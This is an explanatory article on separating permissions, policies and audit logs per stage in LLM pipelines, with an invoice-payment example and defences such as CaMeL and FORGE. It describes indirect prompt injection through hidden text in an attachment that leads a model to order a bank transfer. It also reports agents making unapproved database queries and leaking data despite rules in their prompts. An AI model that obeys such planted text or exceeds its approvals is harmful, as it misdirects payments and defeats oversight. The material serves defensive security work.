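# Separate permissions, rules and audit records for each stage of a multi-step language model pipeline

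## What a multi-step model pipeline is, and what shared permissions expose

A language model pipeline is software that does a job in several connected steps, at least some of which call a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One step might read a document, another might query a database, and a later one might send an email or move money. Like any program that uses a company's files and accounts, a pipeline needs permissions, and somebody has to decide how to assign them.

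The quick way to set up a pipeline's permissions is to give the whole pipeline one login with every permission that any step needs. The alternative is to divide the pipeline into stages, each with its own permissions, rules and audit record. A stage is one or more steps that run under the same permissions, rules and identity. The choice affects how far an attacker can get and how well anyone can reconstruct what happened afterwards.

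### How a pipeline runs

A model never opens a file or sends a payment by itself. It produces text, and ordinary program code does the rest. The code that starts the stages and passes data between them is the orchestrator. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of documentation for developers, describes the loop that runs inside a step:

1. The code sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool takes.
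2. The model replies with either a finished answer or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with.
3. The code runs the operation, using whatever credentials it holds.
4. The result goes into a new prompt along with everything that came before, and the loop repeats until the model stops calling tools.

A tool call is only text until some code acts on it, so code can also block it. But Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives those calls only after they have finished. A company that wants to check an action beforehand has to use a tool that its own code runs.

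The loop also puts whatever a tool returns, including text that a stranger wrote, into the same prompt as the company's own instructions.

Pipelines differ in who picks the next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from 2024, separates workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. The simplest workflow is a fixed chain: each model call works on the output of the one before, sometimes with a programmed check in between. An agent chooses its tools and their order as it goes. In a third arrangement a central model splits up the task and delegates the pieces to other models. (Anthropic's guide calls that central model an orchestrator too, which is a different use of the word.)

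A system's label doesn't reliably show whether it is a fixed chain or an agent. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a system of four "agents", but its Supervisor makes no model call and passes control to the other three in a set order, so the system is a fixed chain. The distinction matters for permissions because the designer of a fixed chain can write down beforehand what each step needs, which is much harder with an agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to limit an agent to the privileges it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable".

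### One invoice, one account

For example, a company's clerk might start a pipeline to pay invoice 44, for 5,000 euros, from supplier 9. The pipeline is a fixed chain of four stages.

| Stage | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| READ | Opens the supplier's email and attachment and extracts the invoice details | The email and its attachment |
| MATCH | Compares the details with the company's confidential purchase orders | Permission to query purchase orders |
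| APPROVE | Decides whether the company should pay | Permission to record a decision |
| PAY | Submits the transfer and emails the supplier a notice | The bank connection and outgoing mail |

To save time, the developer creates one service account, a login for a program rather than a person. The account can read the mailbox, query the purchase orders, record approvals, send mail and use the bank connection. All four stages log in with it and get the same list of tools. On an ordinary day, this works. READ finds an invoice for 5,000 euros, MATCH finds the matching purchase order, APPROVE accepts the invoice and PAY sends the money.

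Arrangements like this seem to be common. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 43% said their organisation's AI agents use shared or generic service accounts. In the same survey, 31% said agents operate under a human user's identity, and 36% said agents have their own dedicated identity (respondents could give more than one answer). While 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, most of those agreed only "somewhat". Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Given this and the sample size, the results are enough to show that shared accounts are not rare, but not to estimate precisely how common they are.

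In a finance department, the shared account also undoes the long-standing rule that the person who approves a payment must not be the person who sends it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI with access to email, procurement and payments can collapse decades of such controls "into one identity". The invoice pipeline still has an APPROVE stage and a PAY stage, but the bank sees them as the same user.

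### From the attachment to the bank

Suppose the attachment to invoice 44 contains an extra line, in white type on a white background, with an instruction to transfer 5,000 euros at once to an attacker's account. The attacker could be the supplier or someone who has broken into supplier 9's mailbox. The clerk would not see the line, but READ extracts all the text in the file, so the line goes into the prompt with the rest. If the model follows the instruction, it outputs a call to the transfer tool, and the code runs the call. The bank accepts the transfer because the login has permission to make transfers, and the money leaves before MATCH or APPROVE has started.

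Removing the transfer tool from READ's list would help, but READ's code would still log in with an account that can access the bank. A more general tool, such as one that runs scripts, could use the same connection.

In a slower attack, the hidden line could instruct the model to report the attacker's account number as the supplier's. MATCH then finds a genuine purchase order, APPROVE receives a plausible invoice, and PAY sends the money to the attacker's account while working normally.

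Both routes start with a prompt injection: text in the data a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. This one is indirect, because the attacker has no access to the pipeline and only writes something that the pipeline later reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the problem is hard to fix. Text typed into a web form could once run as a database command, until programmers began sending commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix. Training and filtering can make the model less likely to follow the injected text.

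In October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security reported an invoice fraud campaign that used prompt injection against AI agents that read email. According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the messages went mostly to financial controllers and contained instructions that a human reader could not see. How often such attacks work depends on the model and on what the model's code can access.

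### What the log would show

When stages share a service account, the log entry for a transfer accurately records the time, amount, payee and account name, but not which stage sent the money. The entry would look the same whether the PAY stage sent it after an approval or the READ stage sent it because of a line in an attachment.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, calls the entity that holds permissions the "unit of accountability" in a computer system, and uses the term "protection group" for one that several individuals share. The invoice account is in effect a protection group with four members, so it identifies the group responsible for an action but not the member. An investigator might still work out what happened by matching timestamps to saved prompts, if the company saved them. That would take an afternoon for one invoice, but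 it could be hopeless with two hundred running at once.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure, in which a coding agent reads a bug report with instructions hidden in it, then leaks the developer's passwords and deletes the project's history. Because the agent runs with the developer's privileges, the logs hold only "seemingly legitimate tool invocations". In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker gets in through a minor tool and approves payments, and the audit logs look normal, which delays detection. Both scenarios are invented, so they show how the failure would work but not how often it happens.

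The 68% figure in the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), is weaker evidence than it looks. In the full report, 32% said they could tell agent actions from human ones "very clearly", and the 68% is everyone else, including anyone who could tell them apart fairly clearly. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that set them off. Both answers can be true, but they don't show that two-thirds of organisations are unable to tell agent actions from human ones.

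### The confused deputy

The transfer from READ is a new version of an accident described in *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Hardy, who calls it "a nearly true story". Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates source code so that a computer can run it. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

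Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and could not specify which to use for each file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its greater authority. READ is in the same position. It holds the company's authority over the bank, takes in text from a supplier who has no such authority, and uses the company's authority to do what the supplier wants.

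Hardy remarks that the code for writing the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. Likewise, READ could run harmlessly for months on a shared account and become dangerous on the day that account gains access to the bank, even though READ itself has not changed.

Hardy's remedy was to pass the compiler a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it, so that the compiler would write debugging output using the user's authority. David C doubts that the same fix would work for a model, which he calls "inherently confusable", because it cannot reliably keep its sources apart. He advises assuming that the confusion will happen and limiting what it can affect. He repeats a rule from an online discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from some party,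 its privileges should drop to that party's. Supplier 9 may send an invoice but may not order transfers from the company's bank, so READ should not be able to order them either.

If applied literally, the rule would also stop PAY, because PAY uses invoice details that came from the supplier's email. Something other than the model has to verify the payee.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

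Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, and the shared account conflicts with two of them. Under least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". READ's job is to read an email, so its access to the bank violates the principle. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. If only PAY can reach the bank, an investigation of a bad transfer starts with PAY.

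Complete mediation means that the system checks authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder added that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which the shared account does not provide. The bank checks the login each time and confirms that the invoice account may make transfers, but nobody checks whether READ may make them.

They were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the modern form of that mistake, in which a system checks permissions once at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated approval. In the invoice pipeline, a check made when the clerk presses the button would come before anyone had read the attachment.

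### What separate stages add

A per-stage design starts by separating what each stage can access. READ gets its own account, which can access only the supplier's email, and its code holds no bank credentials. Four stages is only one way to divide invoice processing, and where to draw the boundaries is a separate question.

Each stage then gets a policy, a set of rules about which actions, resources and argument values it may use. Code outside the model, called the enforcement point, applies the rules to every request. PAY's policy might allow one transfer of at most 5,000 euros to the account the company already has on file for supplier 9.

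The stage also runs with a recorded identity and purpose. For PAY, the record shows that it acts for the company and that the orchestrator called it to settle invoice 44. Finally, each step has an audit record that links the action to that identity and purpose, to the rule that allowed or blocked it, and to the result. If READ requested a transfer under this design, the enforcement point would block it, and the log would record the attempt under READ's name.

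Little of this was settled practice in early 2026. Booth and colleagues listed identification, authorisation, delegation, logging and data-flow tracking as areas for a possible NIST project. They posed much of the substance as questions for public comment, including how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to make its logs tamper-proof.

The extra work of separating the stages is meant to make accountability clearer and reduce cascading misuse, in which misuse of one stage causes unauthorised effects through later ones. Safin and colleagues have measured such misuse in their four-agent pipeline. Separation does not guarantee either benefit, as the invoice example shows. If READ passes along a false account number and PAY's policy fails to check the payee, PAY makes a transfer that it is permitted to make. The record can correctly name PAY, its purpose and its rule without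 showing whether the fault lies with the clerk, the developer or the supplier who let an intruder into its mailbox. A fair test would run the same pipeline with and without the separation, count how many attacks on one stage cause an unauthorised effect through another, and measure how often an investigator can find the stage and the input where things went wrong from the records alone.

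## Where to divide a pipeline into stages

A developer could divide the invoice pipeline differently, for example by splitting READ into one stage for the email and another for the attachment, or by running MATCH and APPROVE together. Every boundary costs something, since somebody has to set up another identity and another policy and decide what data may cross. It is worth the cost where the two sides ought to have different permissions, and four changes in the job are good signs of that:

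- The trust of the input changes, as when a step reads text that a stranger could have written.
- The sensitivity of the data changes, as when a step opens confidential records.
- An outside effect becomes possible, such as a payment, an email or a deletion.
- A different person answers for the result.

READ handles text from a supplier and MATCH opens confidential purchase orders, so how far the data can be trusted and how sensitive they are both change between the two stages. The data stay much the same between MATCH and APPROVE, so the reason to separate them is that different people may be responsible for the results, perhaps a purchasing clerk for the match and a budget holder for the approval. If one person is responsible for both, the two could reasonably share a stage. PAY is the first stage whose mistakes have effects outside the company. It both makes the payment and notifies the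 supplier, and if a model writes the notice, PAY should probably be split into two stages so that this model cannot reach the bank.

### Three things to keep apart

The tests for trust, sensitivity and outside effects matter most in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) describes the danger of giving one model private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Instructions in the untrusted content can make the model send the private data to an attacker. One of Willison's examples is a GitHub tool that combined all three, since it could read public bug reports, open private code repositories and publish changes.

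*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design rule: once a model has taken in untrusted input, the system around it should make it impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The paper extends the rule to the model's output, which must not endanger whatever reads it next.

In the invoice pipeline, private data can leak through the stages' outputs even when their permissions are separate. READ can access only the untrusted content, MATCH can access the private data and PAY can send mail. But suppose READ passes MATCH a free-text summary, and a hidden line in the attachment has inserted a request to add supplier 8's prices to the remarks. MATCH follows the request, PAY copies the remarks into its notice, and supplier 9 learns what a competitor charges. No single stage had permission to do all of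 this. A developer therefore has to consider what will pass between stages when deciding where to divide them.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

An attachment cannot change the order of the stages in a fixed chain, but it can influence an agent that picks each step after reading the last result. Plan-then-execute gives such an agent some of the rigidity of a fixed chain. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

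1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no outside data.
2. It writes a plan, for example a list in which each entry gives a task and the tool it needs.
3. The orchestrator runs the first step with access to that step's tool and no other.
4. The result passes to the next step, which gets its own tool, and so on to the end of the list.

In one example, the plan is to calculate a total and then email it. The model has no email tool during the calculation, so it can't follow an instruction to send an email that is injected at that step.

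This protects the sequence of actions but not the data passed between them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that plans to read a calendar and email the day's schedule to the user's boss. Malicious text in the calendar cannot change the recipient, but it can change the email's content. Likewise, a false account number on invoice 44 could send the money to an attacker even if the pipeline follows its plan.

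*Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a fixed plan also cannot use information discovered while it runs, unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. If the attachment is a credit note, the plan to pay it is wrong. Replanning with the attachment in the prompt would fix this, but would also let the supplier's text influence the plan.

### One model reads, another acts

The "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates reading untrusted text from calling tools. A privileged model can call tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores each value the quarantined model extracts under a name such as $amount. The privileged model can use the name in a tool call without receiving the value, and the code fills in the value when the tool runs.

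An instruction in the attachment now reaches only a model that has no tools to call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes the guarantee that an injection cannot make such an agent call a tool and can only make its answer wrong.

A wrong answer from the quarantined model can still be enough for an attack to succeed, though. Willison acknowledges this in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), which recounts a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But an injected line in the notes causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker.

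### CaMeL

Those researchers, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, proposed a fix in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and puts a program between them:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole job as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
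3. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and carries that record over to any value computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their origins, and the interpreter allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

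For invoice 44, the interpreter would record that an account number came from the supplier's attachment, and a policy could block any transfer to that account.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, banking and travel) and attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with little change in the number of tasks completed. Later work confirmed the security but often found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the full benchmark to compare it with its own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran the banking tasks, and *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small.

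| Rerun of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | 59 of 97 with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | None in completed runs | 18 of 48 | About twice as many with policies off |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 of 13,935 | 24.9% | 59.4% with no defence |

These figures come from different models and settings, so they can't be combined into a single estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task success. In the runs by Garby and colleagues, most of the loss came from the policies, which ruled out many tasks altogether. In those by Xu and colleagues, weak models often could not write a program that ran, and one model failed in 68% of episodes. Stronger models do better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a different benchmark of professional tasks. CaMeL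 cut task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. These tests ran with the policies switched off, so the loss with useful policies would probably be higher.

Garby and colleagues also sorted the banking attacks by what it takes to stop them. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the task would never contain, so settling the plan in advance is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains the tool calls the attack needs. Paying an invoice belongs with these 47 because its plan must include a transfer, so its safety depends on checking the transfer's values.

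CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches a tool call, so the program can do a lot of work before CaMeL detects that the plan breaks a rule. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. Such a check could reject a plan that reaches PAY without passing through APPROVE.

### What may cross a boundary

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection does not automatically carry over when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into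 its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as coming from its user and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the email.

They call this boundary laundering: untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction by crossing from one agent to the next. Their remedy is to give each call between agents two separate fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's privileged model never sees the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with the separate fields. All the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents had used boundary laundering. (GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers caution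 that stronger attacks, adapted to their target, have worked on every frontier model tested.)

Hiding the data works if the next stage only has to move it, but a model in APPROVE has to see the amount to judge whether it is reasonable. A typed channel allows this by restricting the form of the data that passes between stages. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets a quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list fixed in advance, or short combinations of these, but not free text. The paper's shopping agent, for instance, never reads product reviews. It gets two scores from 0 to 10 for each review, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.

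A channel with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, which limits an attacker's influence through such a channel. *L3M* (2026) describes a reader that answers a question about a bug report with one of three fixed words, so each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. An amount in whole cents up to 5,000 euros has about 500,000 possible values, or about 19 bits. A hundred characters of free text can carry around 650 bits, which is enough for an instruction. Even numbers need a size limit, because a long enough number can encode a sentence.

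None of this makes the value true. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave misleading inputs out of scope, and an inflated amount is still a valid number. For invoice 44, code in MATCH can compare the amount with the purchase order. The account number is better left out of the channel. READ passes on the supplier's number, 9, instead, and PAY looks up the account on file.

Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, goes further. Its code allows an action with outside effects only if the user's request states every value that decides whom or what the action affects, such as the recipient and the amount. If the clerk's request gives the invoice, amount and supplier, an attachment cannot change them. When a needed value appears only in the untrusted data, CapLite prompts the user to confirm it. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

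Information can also pass between stages through channels nobody designed. If a program sends a notice only when a confidential balance exceeds some threshold, anyone who receives the notice learns that the balance is above it. CaMeL blocks the simple version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found a way around this protection that depends on a line of code the program skips. They also found that the code that restarts CaMeL after a blocked attempt can leak one bit per restart, and these bits accumulate over repeated restarts.

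### Enforcing the boundary in the operating system

The patterns above control what a model can request. The program that runs a stage needs limits too, because a script that READ runs on an attachment could open files or network connections without using a tool. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that sets such limits with features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program must go through the kernel to open a file or connect to a network.

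Sandlock runs each stage as a separate process and connects the stages with pipes that carry each stage's output to the next. Each stage has its own policy for files, network connections and resources such as memory. Sandlock loads fixed rules, such as which folders a stage may read, into the kernel before the stage starts. A supervisor process outside the stage handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular host. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock blocks the operation.

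In Wang and Zheng's example, one stage reads a confidential file and pipes it to a second, which capitalizes the text. The second stage has no permission to open the file, so an attacker who takes over that stage gets only what the pipe delivers. READ could likewise have access to the folder with invoice 44's attachment but not to the file with the bank credentials. If its model runs on another company's servers, READ also needs a network connection to that company and no other.

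This adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a stage, which hardly matters when a model call takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds. Starting the same small program in Docker, a common way to isolate software, took roughly 44 times as long. Sandlock also allowed and blocked what its policies specified in all ten of Wang and Zheng's tests, though none of the tests involved a model under attack.

An attacker can get past Sandlock's boundaries by controlling the Linux kernel, Sandlock's own supervisor or the agent software that starts the stages, which in the invoice pipeline is the orchestrator. Wang and Zheng still recommend small virtual machines when hostile users share a computer. Sandlock limits what a stage can reach, but not what it writes into the pipe.

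### Where division fails

Some jobs need untrusted text, confidential data and outgoing communication at once. Suppose supplier 9 emails to ask why the company paid less than the invoice amount. A useful reply depends on the supplier's message, the confidential purchase order and outgoing mail. A typed channel could reduce the question to one of several standard reasons and send a prepared answer, but an unusual question would not fit. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) suggests, as a fallback for web agents, showing the model the untrusted text but restricting its actions, and asking the user if the model cannot finish the job that way. For the supplier's question, a person would check the reply before it goes out. This check becomes less reliable as requests increase, because people who approve things all day start approving without reading.

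A job can also require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and an attacker replaces the contents with a different payment request. Debenedetti and colleagues say CaMeL is not meant to stop this attack. The agent that Garby and colleagues built resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both failures were on this task. An invoice from a new supplier, with no account on file and no purchase order, poses much the same problem, and dividing the pipeline into stages cannot show that the invoice is genuine.

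Boundaries also fail when stages share context or storage. If the orchestrator keeps one conversation history and sends all of it to every stage, PAY reads the hidden line that only READ was supposed to see. Shared files can also expose secrets. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that leave passwords in plain text in their state files and logs, where a later task that reads "the recent log" picks them up. Each stage needs a fresh context and its own storage. Any store that two stages do share is a channel between them and needs to be restricted like any other.

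More boundaries can also make a pipeline worse at its job, though the splitting itself may not be the cause. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four specialised agents for each setting, with no other restrictions, the five models completed 71.7% of the tasks on average, against 71.0% for single agents. Performance fell when they restricted what the models could see. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that must fix a bug without reading the bug report, so it has to guess what is wrong. Planning everything in advance also gets harder as a job becomes less predictable. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's desktop, the average plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

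Splitting READ into an email stage and an attachment stage would therefore do more harm than good. Both stages would read text from the same supplier with nearly the same permissions, so an attacker would gain about as much from compromising either one. The model reading the attachment would also no longer see the email, which might say that the attached invoice replaces one the company has already paid.

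## How the rules of one stage are written and enforced

A boundary between two stages has an effect only if code applies different rules on each side of it. A stage's policy lists the permitted actions and resources, limits the arguments, and sets how many times the stage may take each action and when the permission expires. The PAY stage only has to make one transfer and send one notice, so its whole policy fits in a small table.

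| | Transfer | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Submit a bank transfer | Send an email |
| Resources | From the company's payments account to the account on file for supplier 9 | To the address on file for supplier 9 |
| Argument limits | At most 5,000 euros, with invoice 44 as the reference | Standard wording, with only the invoice number, amount and date filled in |
| Number of calls | One | One, after the bank accepts the transfer |
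| Expiry | Ten minutes after PAY starts | Ten minutes after PAY starts |

PAY may do nothing else. The table doesn't mention reading the mailbox, so PAY can't read it.

The call count takes more work to enforce than the other limits. Code can check an amount from the request alone, but to enforce "one transfer" it needs a record of what PAY has already done. It also has to count the transfer before it contacts the bank, or two requests that arrive together could both pass.

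*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a limit on how much of each result goes back to the model. PAY's model needs confirmation that the bank accepted the transfer, but the code can remove the company's balance if the bank's reply includes it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose PAY's model requests a transfer of "5,000.00" euros to supplier 9 for invoice 44. The steps below roughly follow Agentao, a program for running agents that Jin, Jiao and Tong describe in *Agentao* (2026), with details of the invoice pipeline filled in:

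1. The enforcement point normalises the request, which means converting it to a standard form with a known action and typed arguments. "5,000.00" and "5000" become the same number. It rejects a request that it cannot interpret.
2. It looks up the policy for the stage that sent the request. It identifies the stage from the login the stage runs under and ignores any name in the model's text, since a hijacked READ could write that it is PAY.
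3. It compares the request with the policy and decides to allow it, ask a person or deny it.
4. If the answer is yes, it executes the normalised request, using bank credentials that the model never sees.
5. It removes sensitive details from the result and returns the rest to the model. After a refusal, it returns a message telling the model not to try the same thing another way.

Agentao makes the decision in step 3 by checking several layers of rules, starting with safety checks that nothing can override and ending with each tool's own default. If no rule matches, it asks a person when the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call. That default is risky for a stage like PAY, because if a developer adds a tool and forgets to mark it as needing confirmation, Agentao will allow any call to it that no rule covers. Refusing such calls is safer, though it will sometimes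 stop legitimate work.

The check can be very fast. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured a median decision time of under a millisecond for their enforcement tool, FORGE.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the check, and a script that opens its own network connection may bypass it. *ActPlane* (2026) compared enforcement methods on 190 recorded agent runs. Three methods that work at the level of tool calls each detected between 34% and 40% of policy violations, while ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system, detected 77.2%. PAY therefore also needs operating-system limits, such as those Sandlock provides.

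### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

If a developer instead copies PAY's table into its prompt with an instruction to follow it, enforcement depends on the same model that reads the supplier's text. Text that causes the model to do the job wrong can then also cause it to break the rules.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this with an agent that could read classified files and send email. They instructed it in its prompt not to leak data. One document it had to summarise contained instructions that presented a leak as part of a mandatory compliance audit, and in all five trials the agent emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker. When FORGE checked each action, no data leaked in any of three configurations, each tested five times, and the agent still completed its ordinary task every time. Five trials with one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, are too few to estimate a failure rate,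 but they show that instructing an agent not to leak data does not guarantee that it won't.

Agents also break prompt rules when nobody is attacking them. In a second experiment, a group of agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. Over 15 trials without enforcement, they made 40 unapproved queries. When FORGE blocked such queries, the agents asked for approval and tried again. They reached the right answer in all 15 trials with or without FORGE, but enforcement raised the average running time from 59 to 67 seconds.

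Putting the rules in the prompt as well is still useful, because a model given them will waste fewer requests. On an airline customer service benchmark, agents with the rules in their prompt completed 74.7% of tasks, and adding FORGE raised this to 81.5%. The gain came in tasks where FORGE had refused a request, which suggests that a refusal with a reason can help an agent correct its mistake.

### Policies that people write

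When a developer writes a stage's policy before the pipeline runs, nothing in an attachment can change it, so an attacker has to look for something the developer forgot. If PAY's policy limits the amount to 5,000 but leaves out the currency, the enforcement point would allow a transfer of 5,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth far more than 5,000 euros.

Companies usually have their rules in ordinary prose, and it is tempting to have a model translate them into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tried this with 372 written rules and Rego, the language of a widely used program called Open Policy Agent. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the translations passed all the checks. A longer process, which split each rule into parts and tested the resulting code, raised this to 50.3%. The checks included coding style,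 so not every failure was a security hole. But some of the errors are dangerous and hard to notice:

- The model left out an active rule for something the text prohibits. With a single prompt, 62.5% of prohibitions came out wrong.
- It dropped a condition such as "for their team", so the rule covered more people than intended.
- It turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

Each of these can run without an error message. For PAY, the equivalent would be a rule that allows transfers to any supplier instead of only supplier 9. Testing only legitimate payments wouldn't detect it, so the developer also needs to test payments the policy should refuse.

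The people who use an agent can also set its rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that a model passed on to them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

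The people who set rules stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and when asked, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. The study was short and put no real money at risk, but its results are a reason to use "ask" sparingly in a stage policy and to have someone who knows the job write the rules.

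### Policies that a model writes for each job

A developer can't write a policy in advance for every request that a general assistant might receive. Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues introduced in *Progent* (2025), has a model write one for each job. Every rule in it allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions, and includes a fallback for when the enforcement point blocks a call. In a simplified version of this notation, the main rule for PAY would be:

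```
allow submit_transfer
when supplier == 9 and amount <= 5000
     and currency == "EUR" and reference == "invoice 44"
fallback: return an error message
```

Ordinary code applies the rules, checking "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocking any call that matches neither. The notation covers only a call's arguments, so the limit of one transfer and the ten-minute expiry would need separate code.

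The model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else, so an instruction hidden in an attachment cannot influence it. On AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL, this first policy alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 2.5%.

An attacker could still influence the policy through tool descriptions written by an outsider. Most of Progent's failures on a second benchmark happened because an attacker's tool had a name and description much like a legitimate tool's, and the model's policy allowed it.

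The model can also grant too much access without any attacker. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, in a test, ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, often granted more access than the task needed, especially when the request was incomplete or worded for convenience. If the clerk types only "settle invoice 44", the model doesn't know the amount or the supplier. It may leave both unrestricted, so the policy protects very little.

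### Policies that change during the run

Like a fixed plan, a policy written from the request alone can't account for what the agent learns later, such as which tools it needs for a list of tasks in an email. Progent therefore lets a model revise the policy as the agent works. One model call determines whether the latest step could justify a revision, without access to that step's result. If it could, a second call reads the result and drafts the new policy, so instructions hidden in the result can affect the draft.

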